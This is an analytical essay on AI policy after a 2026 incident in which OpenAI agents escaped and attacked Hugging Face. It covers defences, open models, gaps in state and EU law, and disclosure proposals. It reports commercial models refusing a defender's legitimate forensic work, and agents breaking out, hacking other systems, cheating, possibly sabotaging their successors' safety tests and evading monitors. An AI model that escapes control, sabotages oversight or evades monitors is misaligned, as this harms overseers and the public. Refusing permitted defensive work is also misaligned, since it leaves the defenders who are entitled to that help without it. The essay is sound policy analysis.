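Most of these defences were developed in response to human attackers, but many would also work against a misaligned agent. Once a power company has fixed a flaw in its software, neither a criminal nor an agent can exploit it. A supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order no matter who placed it. Early warning may be even more useful against a misaligned agent than against a human attacker, because the signs can appear inside one company weeks before anybody outside is in danger, as they did at OpenAI in May 2026.

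Other defences depend on the attacker being a person. The threat of prison deters some hackers, and might make a developer's managers more careful, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. The technology newsletter Platformer notes in *A big week for AI denialism* that if a criminal uses a commercial model in an attack, the company that runs it can suspend the account or tell the police. If the attacker is the developer's own agent, there is no customer account to suspend, and the developer may not know that anything is wrong.

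Stronger defences outside the developer also do little about harm that begins inside it. If an agent quietly weakens the safety tests for its successor, better security at a hospital will not reveal the sabotage, though it might help later if the successor tries to break in there. Whistleblowers, incident reports and outside scrutiny of the developer are the parts of the programme most likely to expose sabotaged research.

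### Whether defenders can move fast enough

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that defenders can adapt comes from the history of the internet. Worms that spread from computer to computer caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers.

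Automated tools also changed the search for flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, and have long searched on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders had an advantage with these tools because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

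This history suggests that defenders can catch up eventually, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while and that AI could give it to them again. A fuzzer is also much less dangerous than an agent, because it only finds flaws, and somebody then has to work out how to exploit them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, and moved on to other machines within hours.

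Slow adoption can also delay defences. Suppose a country's hospitals replace their vulnerable software at a steady pace over 24 months, and after six months a developer has an agent that can exploit it. Three quarters of the hospitals would still be exposed. Being slow to buy AI for diagnosis or paperwork would not change that. If the hospitals need AI to find the flaws in their software, slow adoption would leave them exposed for longer.

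Governments have not made good use of the time so far. Kapoor and Narayanan call the policy response underwhelming, and blame the vetoes and procedures that have accumulated in the US federal government. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and many organisations outside government to improve their own defences, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, which makes restrictions tempting. When they wrote in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety research. One of the few efforts they could cite was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination on cyber risks.

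Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend slow adoption for some uses while calling for faster adoption in others. A hospital could start using AI to find flaws in its software this year and still wait a decade before letting AI prescribe drugs. But the hospital would be safer because it adopted AI quickly for defence, not because diffusion was slow.

### Hugging Face and the Chinese model

The July attack gave people who wanted fewer restrictions on AI for defenders a striking example. News reports said that leading US models had refused to help Hugging Face, which then turned to Chinese AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) largely confirms this.

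To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face had to give a model large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. It first tried commercial models, which blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours instead of days. Fortune (2026) later reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

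Some accounts exaggerate what the Chinese model did. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes Hugging Face as using it to rein in the agent, but in its disclosure Hugging Face credited the model only with analysing the attack. The US models refused much of the work, but not all of it, and Hugging Face named only one Chinese model. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, which also keeps sensitive data from leaving their systems.

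Reports disagree about who was responsible for the refusals. According to CNA, AI companies restrict hacking tasks because attackers have tricked models by pretending to be defenders. Platformer says the Trump administration made these limits a condition of releasing the models. If the companies chose the limits, they can make exceptions for defenders they trust, but if the government imposed them, the companies may need its permission. OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme by 21 July, just over a week after the attack ended.

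This strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for giving defenders AI. AI helped Hugging Face detect the break-in before OpenAI knew about it, and an open model was good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face was eager to use AI but was hindered by its suppliers' safeguards, so the delay had little to do with slow adoption. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computing power and security staff. A small hospital attacked at the weekend might have no model ready and nobody who could use one.

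### Open models and nonproliferation

Within two weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure, the chip company Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations promised to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort for open models. A coalition led by Nvidia also published a letter arguing that open models help defenders, while acknowledging that a developer cannot control a model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Anthropic did not, although its chief executive said the company wasn't seeking a general ban on open models.

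Kapoor and Narayanan favour wide access for similar reasons. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. They think these policies would gain very little time, because publicly available AI trails the frontier by "at most a few months". Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but governments could at least control enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would focus on restrictions and neglect defences, and that one breakthrough in making training cheaper could then render the restrictions useless.

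Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restrictions could limit freedom. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became essential to online banking, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. These examples are good reasons to be careful with restrictions, but they are weak evidence about misalignment, because encryption software does not pursue a task or break into computers by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept some milder measures. They think voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders more time, and call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

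Even a short lag between closed and open models can leave defenders well behind a developer's own agents. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If a developer held a new model back for as long, and an open model caught up three months after the release, defenders who relied on open models would be nine months behind. During the first six of those months, outsiders might not know what the new model could do.

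Banning open models would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents ran on closed models. Releasing the main model openly would have let outside researchers study its tendency to cheat and let defenders test their systems against the model. But it would not have removed that tendency, and it would have let anyone run copies without safeguards.

Whether an open release reduces the risk therefore depends partly on how good misaligned agents become at hacking. If they remain poor at it, well-equipped defenders may cope with those that escape, but if the agents become far better than the defenders, each open release creates more places from which one could escape. According to Platformer, an open model with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos could plausibly help hackers more than defenders.

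Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, suggests that AI companies replace blanket refusals with controlled access for different users. Companies could then give defenders better tools without releasing a model's weights. To help against misaligned agents, though, this access would have to begin around when a developer starts using the model internally. If defenders have to wait for the public release, the developer's agents may already have had months to find the flaws that defenders need to fix.

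### Three gaps in the law

Defenders and regulators also need to know what they are preparing for. Stix and colleagues expect internal use of very advanced systems to leave governments less prepared, because outsiders will not see those systems develop. They recommend that companies share information about a system with selected government agencies before using it internally and draw up emergency plans with governments in case other safeguards fail.

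Other industries already face this kind of scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit clinical trial plans before testing begins. AI companies have fewer such duties before release. Kwon and Casper studied the main US and European rules and proposals as of January 2026 and found three gaps in how these cover internal use.

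One difficulty is that it is unclear which internal uses of a model the rules cover. A company that relies on a model every day to write code for its successor is using it for operational work, but can also call this research. California and New York require developers to review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It might refer to how long staff use the model, how many use it, or how heavily the company depends on its work.

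Another gap is that many rules assume a product changes only when its developer releases a new version. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March, the system may be able to do far more, but the company can decide that no single change was large enough to report. Staff may also come to depend on an experimental system so gradually that the company never deploys it on any particular day.

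Regulators still often need to know that a system exists before they can demand information about it. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, officials could ask a developer for its code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a system worth asking about. A system used only internally produces no customer complaints or product reviews that might alert them. New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. The state then knows which companies it regulates, but not which systems they use internally.

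### When the duties begin

The table below compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union. It is based on Kwon and Casper's account of the texts in January 2026, except for the European deadlines for incidents, which come from Charnock and colleagues.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | At release, to the public | At release, to the public | When the developer places the model on the market, to regulators |
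| Review of risks | Before release or "extensive" internal use | Before release or "extensive" internal use | Throughout the model's life, including development |
| Updates on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | After changes the developer considers material |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days, including incidents in internal use | Within 72 hours, including incidents in internal use | Within 2 to 15 days, even if the developer never releases the model |

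California and New York both require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law also protects employees who work on such risks and report their concerns, but New York's does not.

The state laws therefore cover internal use. But the public receives a report on a model only when the developer releases that model, and regulators receive summaries they cannot independently check. A developer could meet every deadline while the public knew very little about its most capable system.

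European law is harder to interpret. The code of practice applies to general-purpose models covered by the EU's AI Act, which generally means models that a company has placed on the market. However, under the Act a company can put an AI system into service for its own use, and according to an explanatory passage, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models a company uses internally would be covered. Yet they also say that, for systems used only internally, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed reports are due only when a model is placed on the market. If their first conclusion is right, the detailed reports should be due for many internal systems too.

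Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about the attack on 21 July, one day after it discovered its agents' role. A warning in May, when its staff noticed the first message board, would have been much more useful. A rule about serious incidents might not cover an episode like the one in May, because nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. Developers would also have to report near misses for early warning to work.

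### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers regularly disclose information about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They have four priorities:

- Which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them.
- How the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models.
- Which safeguards the developer has in place.
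- What share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods.

They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer significantly changes how it uses its models. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

Disclosure has risks too. Rivals might learn trade secrets, and a company that sees a competitor move more computing power to internal research might rush to do the same. A misaligned model could also use published details of a monitoring system to evade it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems by redacting public reports and sharing the details confidentially.

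The proposal would tell outsiders much more about training and oversight, but it gives too little weight to persistence and the number of copies. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had been running, but decided this was less important. The July attack suggests that both questions belong in the first reports. A team at OpenAI had seen the first message board by 26 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face came 46 days later, on 11 July. A report every 90 days could also easily have missed the whole sequence, unless OpenAI had treated the message board as a significant change.

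Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little reason to mislead because a written record could later expose them. The risk of exposure probably discourages outright lies, but it does less to prevent omissions. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents.

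Outside evaluators can find problems that a company leaves out of its own account. METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the July attack, but an evaluator there in May might have recognised the danger sooner.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. How much this helps will depend on whether the evaluators can examine internal agents at work and publish what they find. Because the pledges are voluntary, evaluators may also lose access if a company changes its mind, unlike government inspectors at a nuclear plant, who have legal authority to be there.

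### Where the two sides still conflict

Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics can all support most of these measures. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say greater transparency is helpful whatever one expects from AI. The joint statement in Asterisk also supports disclosure and outside audits.

The conflict over open models is harder to resolve because open releases reduce the concentration of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor but also make a dangerous system harder to contain. The two sides could agree to give defenders early access to a closed model and still disagree about whether its developer should ever release the weights.

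Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators, so that one agency's mistake does not leave everyone unprotected. A ban on runaway AI improvement, such as the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would instead require governments to coordinate much more closely and check each other's compliance. California and New York are a small example of overlapping regulation, with different deadlines and employee protections. But both states rely on developers' own summaries of how they use their models internally, so one regulator may miss the same problems as the other.
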